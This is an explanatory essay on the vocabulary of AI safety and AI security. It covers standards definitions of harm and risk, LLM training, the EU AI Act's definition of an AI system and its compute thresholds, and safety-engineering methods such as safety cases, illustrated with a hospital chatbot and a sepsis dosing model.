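# AI systems, AI safety, LLM safety and AI security: what the terms mean and how they relate

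## The basic words: harm, risk, accident and attack

"AI safety" is a common name for work that keeps artificial intelligence (AI) from doing harm. People who say they work on AI safety may do quite different things. One tests whether a self-driving car stops at red lights. Another checks whether a bank's software turns down loan applicants because of their ethnicity. A third trains a chatbot, a program that converses in ordinary language, to refuse when a user asks how to build a weapon. A fourth studies how to keep a future AI from wiping out humanity.

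They also disagree about which of these jobs to call "AI safety". Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* reports that experts all take "AI security" to mean protecting models from outside threats such as hacks and data breaches, though it quotes only two such experts by name, so the agreement may not be universal. Some experts want "AI safety" to mean that a product works reliably, as when a medical tool recognises the symptoms of a disease. Others include biased decisions, fake images of real people, and the tricks by which users get a chatbot to do what its makers trained it to refuse. The choice of meaning therefore affects which job people are funding when they pay for "AI safety".

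Everyone in this dispute borrows words for danger that engineers used long before AI, though not always with the same meaning. To illustrate them all, suppose a hospital gives its nurses a chatbot that answers questions about drug doses.

### Harm that nobody intends

The usual starting point is *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft technical standards, published by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC). It defines *harm* as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A patient who falls ill from an overdose has suffered harm in this sense. The definition fits a car crash well but the biased loan badly, since an applicant whom the bank unfairly refuses has lost an opportunity but not obviously any health or property. Safety engineers have broadened the definition a little.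 *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how AI developers argue that their most capable systems are safe, notes that they increasingly count some psychological harm. Much of the disagreement over AI safety is about how much further to broaden it.

A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, such as the chatbot's tendency to make up a dose when it does not know one. ISO/IEC distinguish a hazard from a *hazardous event*, which here would be the moment when the chatbot gives a nurse a made-up dose. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science for policymakers, uses "hazard" for any event or activity that could cause harm. Such differences are common enough that the British product safety regulator, OPSS, wrote its *Risk Lexicon* so that its staff would know which meaning of "risk", "hazard" or "harm" a colleague had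 in mind.

*Risk* combines the probability of a harm with its severity. If the chatbot is equally likely to invent a dose of vitamin C and a dose of morphine, the morphine carries the greater risk because a wrong dose can do more harm. ISO/IEC split the probability into exposure to the hazard, the chance that the hazardous event occurs, and the chance of then avoiding or limiting the harm. For the hospital, these are how often nurses consult the chatbot, how often it invents a dose, and how often a pharmacist catches the mistake. Having a pharmacist check every dose can therefore lower the risk without any change to the chatbot.

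ISO/IEC do not fix a formula for the combination. An older tradition does. *Definitions and Terminology*, a chapter from a book on safety engineering, defines risk as the expected value of the severity of harm and traces the idea to a paper that Abraham De Moivre published in 1711. One multiplies the severity *s* of each possible outcome by its probability *p* and adds the results:

risk = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + p₃s₃ + …

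A hazard with a 1 in 100 chance each year of injuring one person and a hazard with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance each year of injuring 10,000 people are equal under this formula, because both come to 0.01 expected injuries a year. Two people can accept the formula and still work on very different things, because they disagree about the probabilities or because one thinks human extinction is worse than the sum of the deaths in it.

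Something can be "safe" and still carry some risk. ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. Because the word "safety" is likely to mislead, they advise standard-writers to avoid it where they can, and to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

ISO/IEC do not define *accident*. In ordinary use it means a harmful event that nobody intended, as when a nurse gives the made-up dose in good faith. An accident can happen without anything breaking. Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, a proposal about Chinese technical vocabulary, points out that a car's perception system can be dangerous without a hardware fault if it does not perceive well enough.

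### Harm that somebody intends

An *attacker*, or adversary, is a person or group that tries to cause harm, disrupt a system or get something they have no right to. A criminal who plants false dose tables on web pages that the hospital's chatbot reads is an attacker. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) describes security problems in terms of an adversary, an asset and a *vulnerability*. An asset is anything of value, such as the patients' records or the model itself. A vulnerability is a weakness that the adversary can exploit. The chatbot is vulnerable because it treats any web page it finds as reliable.

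Even *vulnerability* can cover accidents as well as attacks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a glossary of definitions from its publications, and several of its definitions of *vulnerability* include a weakness that somebody triggers by accident. A nurse who pastes an out-of-date dose table into the chatbot would be triggering a weakness this way.

*Misuse*, in discussions of AI, usually means deliberately using a working system to cause harm. For example, a would-be poisoner asks a chatbot how much of a drug would kill someone, and it answers correctly. The chatbot has not malfunctioned, and nobody has broken into it. Bengio and colleagues call this malicious use. ISO/IEC use the phrase "reasonably foreseeable misuse" differently, to mean a use that the supplier did not intend but that follows from predictable human behaviour, including that of children and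 elderly people. A tired nurse who asks a chatbot built for adult doses about a child's dose is misusing it in this innocent sense. Lin and colleagues use "misuse" for both kinds, so readers have to check which one a writer means.

### How a large language model is made

The hospital's chatbot would almost certainly run on a large language model, or LLM, a model that has learned from a great deal of text to predict what comes next. The model consists largely of numbers, called *weights*, which set how strongly each of its many small calculating units acts on others. Its knowledge isn't written in line by line but comes from a training procedure that adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. Bengio and colleagues divide the work of developing a model into stages, though in practice the stages overlap and different companies sometimes carry them out.

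Developers first collect text, much of it from the internet, and clean it by removing duplicates and some of the harmful material. They then pretrain the model on a huge number of examples. At each point in a text, the model has to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. After "The capital of France is", for example, it should give a high probability to "Paris". If it doesn't, the training procedure changes the model's weights so that its prediction is closer next time. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but poor at following instructions. Given a question, it may write more questions, because lists of questions are common in text.

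A second round of training, called post-training, teaches the model to follow instructions. Developers show it examples of good answers. They also have it produce its own answers and reward the better ones, using people's ratings or, in fields like mathematics where an answer is right or wrong, an automatic check. Many recent models learn at this stage to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers also use post-training to teach the model to refuse certain requests. Refusal is a learned tendency, like the rest of the model's behaviour, and Bengio and colleagues report that users can sometimes get round it by rewording a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

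Developers combine a model with other parts, such as a chat window, web access and a filter that blocks harmful questions or answers, to make an AI *system* (a term that laws define more exactly). In Bengio and colleagues' example, GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is a system. The developers then deploy the system on a website or through an interface that other companies can build on. The hospital's supplier would probably rent a model through such an interface instead of training one. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, and cannot recall them afterwards. After release, developers commonly update the system and watch how people use it.

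An *agent* is a system that can act as well as answer. Its developers give the model tools, such as a web browser, a memory and the ability to run code, and add software that lets it repeatedly plan a step, use a tool and read the result before planning the next step. If insulin is running low, a chatbot can draft an order for more, while an agent can also place it. Bengio and colleagues think agents heighten the risk from ordinary errors because a nurse has a chance to catch a wrong figure on a screen, but an agent may have acted on it before anyone looks.

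### Safety and security in ordinary use

Engineers have mostly used "safety" for protection against accidents and "security" for protection against attacks. Everyday English makes roughly the same distinction. *Feeling sure about 'safety' and 'security'*, in The Christian Science Monitor, explained that a safe road is one you can travel without skidding or hitting a pothole, while a secure road is one you can travel without meeting armed insurgents. But people also say "safe streets" to mean streets without crime, even though crime is deliberate.

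Lin and colleagues use an example from communications to show why the contrast matters to engineers. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line. She attaches a checksum, a short number that she calculates from the message by a fixed public method. Bob repeats the calculation on what he receives, and if his number differs from hers, he knows that something has garbled the message. But if an eavesdropper, Eve, alters the message on purpose, she can calculate the correct checksum for her version and attach that, and Bob will not notice the change. To guard against Eve, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key only she and Bob hold.

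A 32-bit checksum lets through about one random corruption in four billion, but it lets through all of Eve's forgeries. An engineer can estimate how often noise will cause errors, but an attacker studies the defences, so a low rate of failure in normal use is no evidence of security. Security is no evidence of safety either. Lin and colleagues mention cars that drive safely but can be hacked remotely, and medical systems that protect their data well but are unsafe for patients because of bias.

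Zhao takes another distinction from the computer scientists Bloomfield and Rushby: safety concerns the harm a system does to its surroundings, and security the harm its surroundings do to the system. Zhao grants that this definition is incomplete. It also doesn't always match the distinction between accident and attack. The would-be poisoner acts deliberately, which suggests security, but the harm is to people outside the chatbot, which suggests safety. Bengio and colleagues put malicious misuse under safety and use "security" for resistance to technical interference such as cyberattacks.

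Many people speak languages that use one word for both "safety" and "security". German has *Sicherheit*. Spiekermann adds Spanish *seguridad*, Portuguese *segurança* and Swedish *säkerhet*, and claims that most languages are like this, but four European examples are weak evidence for that. An English speaker quoted in *Security Culture* wonders whether a German *Sicherheitskultur* is meant to protect people from danger or to stop them from breaking the rules that protect them. Such words also don't necessarily combine the meanings of "safety" and "security". *Security, Sicherheit, ānquán* (2024), a linguistic study based on large collections of texts, concludes that the English, German and Chinese words differ in meaning more than many people would expect.

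Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so "AI safety" and "AI security" become the same phrase, and the engineers' term "security-informed safety" becomes roughly "anquan-informed anquan". Zhao claims only that Chinese researchers have to rebuild the distinction from context each time, not that they are unaware of it. He imagines reviewers assessing a self-driving car. An attacker could get past the check on software updates and change how the car perceives the road. If the documents call this simply an *anquan* problem, the reviewers may ask whether the list of hazards is complete and never ask who might attack. Zhao offers no real review that went wrong in this way. He proposes that authors write *anbao*, a word already used for protective security, whenever they mean security, and leave the official names of laws and standards unchanged.

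### Three views and two fields

English has both words, but the meaning of "AI safety" is still unsettled. The paper *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) distinguishes three conceptions. The engineering view treats AI safety as safety engineering applied to AI, aimed at freedom from unacceptable risk of harm in a stated context of use. The catastrophe view treats it as chiefly the prevention of catastrophic or existential harm from advanced AI, where "existential" means a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. The all-harms view covers all work to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, including biased lending and invasions of privacy.

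Two working fields span these views. LLM safety is work to keep language models, and products built on them, from producing harmful outputs, taking harmful actions or helping people do harm. AI security is work to protect AI systems, their data and their weights against deliberate attack. In the hospital, people in LLM safety would work on the made-up doses and the poisoner's question, while people in AI security would guard the patients' records. People in both fields might reasonably see the false dose tables that the criminal planted on the web as part of their work.

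## What counts as an AI system

The hospital's chatbot is an AI system by any current definition, but the spreadsheet a pharmacist uses to average last month's morphine doses probably isn't. Lawyers and engineers disagree about many programs in between. This matters in the European Union (EU) because much of its AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies only to AI systems. A company that breaks the Act's bans can be fined up to 7% of its annual worldwide turnover, according to *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), an article on the legal blog Data Protection Report.

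### The EU definition in seven parts

Article 3(1) of the Act defines an AI system in one long sentence. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) break that sentence into seven elements:

1. "Machine-based system". This covers anything that computes with hardware and software, including quantum computers and even biological ones.
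2. "Designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The system must have some independence from people. The bar is low: a program that waits for someone to type in data clears it if the program then produces an output that nobody controlled by hand or specified exactly.
3. "May exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The system may go on learning while people use it, so that the same input later gets a different output.
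4. "For explicit or implicit objectives". Developers may write a goal into the code, such as a cost to minimise, or the goal may show only in how the system behaves. An objective differs from an *intended purpose*. The chatbot's objective might be to answer questions accurately from a set of documents, while its intended purpose is to help nurses on a ward.
5. "Infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The system must work out how to get from input to output by means of an AI technique.
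6. "Predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". These are the Act's examples of outputs. A recommendation that takes effect automatically, without a person weighing it, becomes a decision.
7. "Can influence physical or virtual environments". A robot arm moves objects, and other systems change data or software.

A system does not need to have every element throughout its life. Some may be present only while developers build it, and others only while people use it.

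The word "may" makes adaptiveness optional. An LLM's weights normally stay fixed between updates, so the hospital's chatbot can answer nurses' questions without learning from them and still count as an AI system. If the Act required learning after deployment, it would exclude many of the products that prompted people to regulate AI.

### Why "infers" does most of the work

Most of the other elements exclude very little. The pharmacist's spreadsheet runs on a machine, calculates an average without further help, serves a goal, and produces a number that may change what the pharmacy orders. Only the inference requirement clearly excludes it. The Commission calls inference an "indispensable condition", and the law firm summary *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (Orrick, 2025) also treats it as a key element.

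The European Union's *Recital 12*, an explanatory note to the Act, gives the reason for the condition. Legislators wanted to separate AI from "simpler traditional software", particularly programs that automatically carry out rules written only by people.

Machine-learning engineers usually say "inference" when they mean running a finished model on new input. In that sense the chatbot infers each time it answers a nurse. If the Act meant no more than this, though, it would be hard to say why a spreadsheet formula doesn't infer too, since it also turns an input into an output. The Commission therefore gives the word a broader sense, which includes how the system came to have its method in the first place. It recognises two families of technique:

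- *Machine learning*, in which a system learns from data how to achieve an objective. The data may be examples that people have labelled, unlabelled material in which the system finds patterns, or the results of its own trial and error.
- *Logic- and knowledge-based approaches*, in which a system draws conclusions from facts and rules that human experts have encoded.

The second family makes the definition wider than many people expect, because it admits systems that have never learned anything from data.

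### Where the wording came from

The EU took most of its definition from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. In May 2019, the OECD first defined an AI system as a machine-based system that can, for a set of human-defined objectives, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. Its member countries approved a revised definition in November 2023 (OECD, 2024).

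The OECD has explained each change. It dropped "human-defined" because people don't directly program all of a system's objectives. ChatGPT, for example, acquired its objectives partly from imitating human text and partly from people's ratings of its answers. The OECD added that a system "infers" from its input, to stress how much the input matters. It added "content" to make clear that the definition covers systems that write text or make images, although it regards content as technically a kind of prediction, recommendation or decision. It changed "real" environments to "physical" ones because virtual environments are also real, in that a system can act on them and get a response.

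The last change added adaptiveness, to cover systems that adjust to their user, such as voice recognisers. The OECD put this in a separate sentence, where it states only that AI systems vary in how autonomous and adaptive they are. The EU moved both ideas into the main sentence of its definition, and the Commission now reads autonomy as a necessary condition for being an AI system.

The two bodies also explain inference differently. The OECD's example is an image recogniser that passes a picture's pixels through a neural network to produce a label, which is what engineers call inference. The Commission reads "infers how to generate outputs" as referring to the building phase. A lawyer who used the OECD's explanation to settle a dispute about the EU's definition could therefore go wrong, even though the key words of the two definitions are nearly the same.

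American federal law stayed closer to the 2019 version. The U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024) chapter defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that pursues "human-defined objectives", and doesn't list content among the outputs. It also requires the system to perceive an environment, turn those perceptions into models by automated analysis, and use the models to formulate options. A program that only applies rules entered by experts would probably not meet the second requirement, so American law may cover fewer old-fashioned expert systems than EU law does. This definition is for one chapter of the Code, and other American laws can use their own.

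ISO/IEC 22989, a 2022 standard on AI terms from the same bodies that wrote the safety guide, describes an AI system as an engineered system that generates outputs such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. The standard leaves inference out of that description and defines it separately, as reasoning from known premises to conclusions, where a premise may be a fact, a rule, a model or raw data. The Commission maintains that its reading does not contradict this.

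### What the Commission leaves out

The Commission excludes four groups of software from the definition. *Basic data processing* follows fixed instructions that people wrote, such as listing every customer who bought a certain product last month. The Commission treats software that only describes data similarly, so a dashboard that charts sales by region is not AI if it doesn't also recommend what to sell.

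*Classical heuristics* are rules of thumb for finding a good enough answer when an exact one would take too long. *Simple prediction* covers forecasts that a basic statistical rule could match, such as guessing that tomorrow's temperature will equal last week's average. The test for simple prediction is how well the system performs, not how it works, so read literally, it would exclude an elaborate neural network that forecasts no better than the average.

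The exclusion of the fourth group, systems for improving *mathematical optimisation*, is the hardest to defend because some of these systems learn from data. Weather forecasters may use machine learning to approximate how clouds form, since simulating the physics in full takes too long. Satellite operators may use it to predict traffic and allocate bandwidth. The Commission concedes that such systems can infer, but excludes them because, in its view, they don't go beyond "basic data processing" and adjust themselves only to compute more efficiently. It suggests that one sign a system belongs in this group is that people have used it in an established way for many years.

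### Five programs

The spreadsheet average is the easiest case because a person has fixed both steps, adding the doses and dividing by how many there are. The Commission explicitly excludes ordinary spreadsheets, along with software that calculates a population average. If the pharmacist used last month's average to forecast next month's demand, it would still be only simple prediction. The spreadsheet exclusion covers only spreadsheets without AI functions, so it doesn't apply to one with a built-in AI assistant.

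A rule-based expert system is harder to classify. Suppose doctors write several hundred rules of the form "if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, consider meningitis", and a program combines them to suggest a diagnosis. In its guidelines, the Commission gives early medical expert systems as a prominent example of AI. Yet people wrote all the rules, and Recital 12 excludes programs that run on rules written only by people. The best way to reconcile the two is probably that the program has to derive the diagnosis, because nobody wrote one down for each possible patient. But the Commission also mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" elsewhere in the guidelines, without explaining how to recognise one.

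A traditional chess program uses minimax. It looks several moves ahead and scores each position it reaches with a formula, which might give nine points for a queen and one for a pawn. It then chooses the move that leaves it best off if the opponent always makes the best reply. The Commission classes such a program as a classical heuristic, and so not AI, because it can assess a position without having learned from data. But expert systems count as AI, and they needn't learn from data either. Minimax is also a search method, and the Commission lists "search and optimisation methods" among the logic-based techniques that count as AI. A chess program that learned by playing millions of games against itself would clearly count as AI.

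A spam filter usually counts as an AI system. Its developers collect emails that people have labelled "spam" or "not spam", and the filter learns which patterns go with each label. The Commission uses this as its example of learning from labelled data. If an office manager instead types in a list of forbidden words and the filter blocks every email that contains one, people have written all the rules, so the filter is ordinary software, even though it might block nearly the same emails.

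The LLM chatbot meets every element of the definition. It runs on computers and writes answers that nobody specified in advance. Its model learned from a large amount of text to predict the next token, a form of machine learning that the Commission cites. Its output is content, which can influence the nurse who reads it or, if the system is an agent, the order that goes to a supplier.

### Complaints about the line

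One complaint is that the definition is too broad. Its elements are so general that what it covers depends almost entirely on one word, and the Commission interprets that word to include some decades-old software made of hand-written rules. The Commission can answer that it expects the "vast majority" of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act, which bans a few practices and puts duties on high-risk systems and on certain others that must disclose their use of AI.

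The other complaint, that the exclusions are arbitrary, is harder to answer. Data Protection Report finds no obvious logic in which examples the guidelines include and exclude, and argues that they magnify contradictions already in Recital 12. Matheson's *EU Commission publishes Guidelines on definition of an "AI system"*, a law firm's note, concludes that businesses did not get the legal certainty they had hoped for. The chess program and the "non-AI" expert systems support these criticisms.

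Logistic regression may matter more in practice. A bank might use this statistical method to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan. A computer fits the formula to the bank's past loans, so the system learns from data. But the Commission names logistic regression as a traditional, well-established method in its passage on optimisation, and the passage is so unclear that a bank could read it as excluding its loan software. An unfair refusal harms an applicant just as much when the method is old.

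The Commission replies in its guidelines that nobody should apply the definition mechanically. It wants people to assess each system on its own characteristics, and says that no complete list of what is in or out is possible. This is reasonable, because a rigid list would soon go out of date as the technology changes. But it doesn't explain why two similar systems get different answers today, and it offers limited help to a company that needs to know before launch whether the Act applies.

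The European Commission's guidelines on the definition of an AI system aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the definition means. The European Commission (2025) issued a first version on 6 February 2025, and the version on its AI Act help site is dated 29 July 2025. In *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition*, it committed to updating them as new cases arise.

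The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, left the definition of an AI system unchanged. It changed other definitions in Article 3, adding two for sizes of company and narrowing "safety component", a term that helps decide which systems are high-risk, because legislators feared that the old wording covered too many systems. The amendments also kept a separate rule on data for high-risk AI systems that don't involve training models. Such a rule makes sense only if some AI systems don't learn from data, which supports the Commission's view that expert systems can count as AI systems.

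### A model is not yet a system

The Act distinguishes the model that the hospital's supplier rents from the chatbot that the supplier builds on it. Under recital 97, models are essential components of AI systems but are not systems themselves, because they need further components, such as a user interface, to become systems. This distinction also underlies a later dispute over whether a model can be safe on its own or only as part of a system.

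JD Supra's *Zooming in on AI* points out that the Act doesn't define "AI model" in general. An American executive order of 2023 did, and although it has since been revoked, the U.S. Code still prints it as a note. The order defined a model as a component of an information system that uses computational, statistical or machine-learning techniques to produce outputs from inputs, and an AI system as any software, hardware or tool that operates "in whole or in part using AI". Under the second definition, adding one small AI feature to the hospital's records software would make all of it an AI system.

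The boundary can matter in disputes over responsibility. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) discusses Clearview AI, an American company that trained a facial recognition system on up to three billion images. Regulators argued that the system violated people's privacy. Clearview replied that its algorithm was a neutral component because it was separate from the database of embeddings, the strings of numbers that represent each face. Clearview could continue operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. The paper attributes this mainly to differences in privacy law, so the case is not evidence that Clearview's argument works.

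Agents fit the distinction fairly well. The European Commission says that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system, because it usually has an interface. The Commission says only "typically" because the Act doesn't define agents and people use the word for several different things.

### General-purpose AI models

The Act does define one kind of model, the *general-purpose AI model*, and gives its providers separate duties. Under Article 3(63), the model must show "significant generality" and be able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and others must be able to build it into a variety of systems. The definition applies whether the provider sells access online or lets people download the weights. It excludes models that a developer uses only for research or prototyping before release.

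"Significant generality" is hard to measure, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a numerical indicator. A model should normally count if it meets two conditions:

- its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic sums that computer chips perform
- it can generate language, as text or speech, or can turn text into images or video

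Training compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters (mostly weights) multiplied by the amount of training data. By a common rule of thumb for language models,

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

A model with one billion parameters would therefore reach 10²³ FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens, while a model with 100 billion parameters would need only about 170 billion. The Commission chose compute because developers can estimate it fairly easily and it combines model size and the amount of data in one number. It raised the threshold after a public consultation, having found that its examples of smaller models came from academic groups and other non-commercial researchers. Even so, The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that Epoch AI, a research group, had identified at least 201 models trained with that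 much compute, and possibly another 126.

The Commission admits that compute is an imperfect proxy and allows exceptions. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if its developer trained it with ten times the threshold compute. A model below the threshold can qualify if it is competent at enough different tasks. These guidelines don't bind providers either, though the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

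A company that modifies someone else's model may itself become the provider of a general-purpose model. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, another law firm's summary, says the modification must significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or risk. The indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the hospital's supplier lightly adjusted a rented model to use medical vocabulary, it would use far less compute than that and would remain the provider of a system that contains someone else's model.

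The Act itself sets a higher threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Above it, the law presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk", meaning risk that is specific to the most advanced models and can significantly affect the EU market. The provider then has extra safety and cybersecurity duties.

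## AI safety as a branch of safety engineering

Supporters of the engineering view think AI can use the same idea of safety that engineers have applied for decades to keep reactors, aircraft and railways from hurting people. Once a hospital or carmaker builds a model into its equipment, the model becomes another part that can fail. The US Department of Transportation's *Understanding AI Risks in Transportation* (2024) takes this approach and recommends finding, assessing and reducing AI hazards before they reach the roads or the national airspace.

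Ibrahim Habli, who works on safety-critical systems at the University of York, defines AI safety in *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (2024) as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". He explains the definition part by part.

Habli's definition of *harm* adds psychological harm to the ISO/IEC list of injury, damage to property and damage to the environment. He also wants AI safety to cover discrimination, misinformation and loss of privacy. This scope is broader than that of the standards, but he wants to keep the specialist methods that engineers built for physical harm.

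*Risk* has its usual engineering meaning, but Habli warns that estimates of it depend on uncertain judgements about the training data and how people will use the product, so risk is not simply a fact to be calculated. *The Missing Variable* (2025) reviewed methods of calculating risk and found that none of their formulas included a term for such social and technical circumstances.

Whether a risk is *unacceptable* depends on who bears it and what they get in return. A patient who would otherwise wait six hours might accept some risk from a program that decides who sees a doctor first, but might refuse the same risk if a nurse were free. Habli treats this as a social decision in which patients or their representatives, such as regulators, should take part.

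*Use* makes safety depend on the setting, including the other software, the hardware, the physical surroundings and the people involved. A diagnostic model may be safe with doctors who have time to check its output, but unsafe in a hospital that bought it to make up for a shortage of doctors. *Caused by* includes indirect causes. A driverless car's software can cause a crash directly, while the diagnostic model does harm through a doctor who trusts it, and the original mistake may lie in how someone collected the data. *Freedom* is rarely certain, so engineers have to state how confident they are and why.

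### From hazard to safety case

The method that goes with this definition has four steps: identify the hazards, estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, reduce the risk, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a project on sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. A model learned how to treat sepsis through reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error with rewards. Its recommendations included doses of vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure.

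The hazard was a sudden change in dose. Lowering the dose too fast can make a patient's blood pressure collapse, and raising it too fast can push the pressure too high or disturb the heart's rhythm. The team counted a change as large if it exceeded 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute between one dose and the next. Clinicians had made a large change in 60 of 2,160 cases (3%), while the model recommended one in 756 of the same cases (35%).

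To reduce the risk, the team changed the model's training. A model in training adjusts itself to make a number called the *loss* as small as possible, and the team added a new term to the loss:

λ × max(|change in dose| − 0.75, 0)

This term is zero for small changes and grows as the change rises above 0.75, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The team also gave the model the relative change in dose as an input. The retrained model recommended a large change in 170 cases (8%).

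The last step remains, because 8% is more than twice the clinicians' rate. Someone has to either argue that this rate is tolerable, perhaps because a doctor confirms every dose, or reduce it further. The percentages also measure only how often the hazard would arise, not how many patients it would injure.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) sets out the order in which engineers usually prefer to reduce risk: make the design itself safe, then add guards, and then inform the user. Retraining the sepsis model improves the design. A separate program that blocked every large change would be a guard, and a warning on the screen would be information. In Britain, risk should be reduced until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means a company may stop when the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the gain.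 According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a named "risk owner" then decides whether to accept the risk that remains, called the *residual risk*.

The results go into a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Offshore oil companies followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and the high-rise housing sector after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. The regulator sets a goal, and the operator has to show how it meets that goal. This approach suits a fast-changing technology because detailed rules soon become outdated.

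Safety cases have a mixed reputation, though. After the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006, a review warned that safety cases could become a paper exercise. Habli and colleagues concede that industries adopt them because they look sensible, without conclusive evidence that they work. The same lack of evidence applies when AI developers borrow the method.

### The standards

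IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electrical and electronic systems meant to prevent accidents, such as a circuit that shuts down an overheating boiler. ISO 26262 adapts it to cars. Engineers who follow IEC 61508 give each safety function a target called a *safety integrity level*, or SIL, based on how much risk the function has to remove. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) lists the levels, which range from SIL 1, where the function may fail up to one time in ten when it is needed, to SIL 4, the strictest, where it may fail at most one time in 10,000.

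These standards fit AI poorly. Engineers normally check software against a specification of what it should do, but a model that recognises pedestrians learns from examples instead. If the examples include nobody in a wheelchair, engineers cannot find the gap by reading the code. A model that keeps learning after release also drifts from the version engineers tested. ISO/IEC report that mature standards for functional safety, the field that IEC 61508 covers, do not deal with AI, and that some forbid it. ISO 21448 does include some material on AI. It covers systems that are dangerous because they perform too poorly, even though nothing has broken, which is the problem Zhao raised about a car's perception.

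ISO/IEC's 2024 document is meant to fill the gap and covers three ways of using AI. First, AI can be the safety device itself, such as a camera that stops a factory press when a hand comes near. Second, a conventional device can keep an AI system safe, such as a speed limiter on an AI-driven vehicle. Third, engineers can use AI to help them design a safety system. The second use is probably the easiest to defend, because engineers can test the speed limiter by established methods without having to trust the AI.

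The document provides information, not requirements. ISO/IEC are developing a fuller specification, TS 22440, whose first part will contain requirements. ISO/IEC's comment period on a draft of the third part, a set of examples, closed in April 2026. According to BSI, the British standards body, the work also considers how security threats can affect an AI system's safety.

### Two severe errors a year

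Suppose a group of hospitals uses a triage model, which sorts arriving patients by urgency, 200,000 times a year. Once in every 100,000 uses it makes a severe error, such as sending someone with a heart attack to the back of the queue. The expected number of severe errors is

200,000 × 1/100,000 = 2 a year.

Nobody can tell from the error rate alone whether the model is safe, because the same rate can lead to different amounts of harm in different uses. If a nurse sees every patient within ten minutes and catches nine errors in ten, one error gets through every five years. If the hospitals put the model on a telephone line that tells some callers to stay at home, both of each year's errors may get through. If a national health service uses it 20 million times a year, it will make 200 severe errors.

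The answer also depends on what rate people accept. Khlaaf and Myers West report that Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year per 10,000 people. If every severe triage error were fatal and every patient came once a year, each patient's yearly risk of death would be one in 100,000, a tenth of Starr's limit. That alone would not make the model acceptable, because ALARP would require the hospitals to halve the errors if they could do so cheaply.

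Engineers sometimes take the accepted rate from the service a system will replace. Habli and colleagues describe a wildfire-detection satellite whose safety requirements were to identify 95% of the active fires its instrument captured and to raise no more false alarms than an existing service, which averaged 52 a month. The hospitals could likewise compare the triage model with their nurses. If nurses make four severe errors per 100,000 patients, they make eight a year, and switching to the model would prevent six of them.

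Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as a threshold for the military systems they discuss, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. Habli is also wary of this threshold, because clinicians' past results may be a poor guide to new situations. These are good reasons not to rely only on comparing AI with people, but a hospital that ignored the comparison completely might keep the more dangerous of its two options.

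The error rate is also hard to measure. A model that makes one severe error per 100,000 uses will get through a test of 10,000 cases without a severe error about 90% of the time. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than one in 100,000, the hospitals would need about 300,000 representative cases with no severe errors, which is a year and a half of normal use. Testing alone will rarely be enough, so a safety case also needs evidence about the design, the training data and the nurses' checks.

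### How the word has widened

Many people now use "safety" for much more than this method was built to handle. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) explain the change using psychologist Nick Haslam's idea of *concept creep*, a gradual widening in the meaning of words to do with harm. "Bullying", for example, once meant repeated and deliberate aggression by children towards weaker children. It widened horizontally to new kinds of behaviour, such as online abuse and the shunning of adults at work, and vertically to milder behaviour, such as single or unintentional acts.

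Fearnley and Habli compare the meaning of "safety" in AI with the traditional engineering list of harms. They think the term has widened horizontally, mainly to include existential risk and systemic injustice, such as biased hiring software and damage to democracy. Britain's AI Safety Institute, for instance, counted systemic discrimination among the "safety-relevant properties" of AI. The term has also widened vertically to cover milder effects on wellbeing, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or the anxiety that social media feeds can cause. Fearnley and Habli attribute much of the change to the technology, since older systems such as boiler controllers could not act as companions or spread propaganda.

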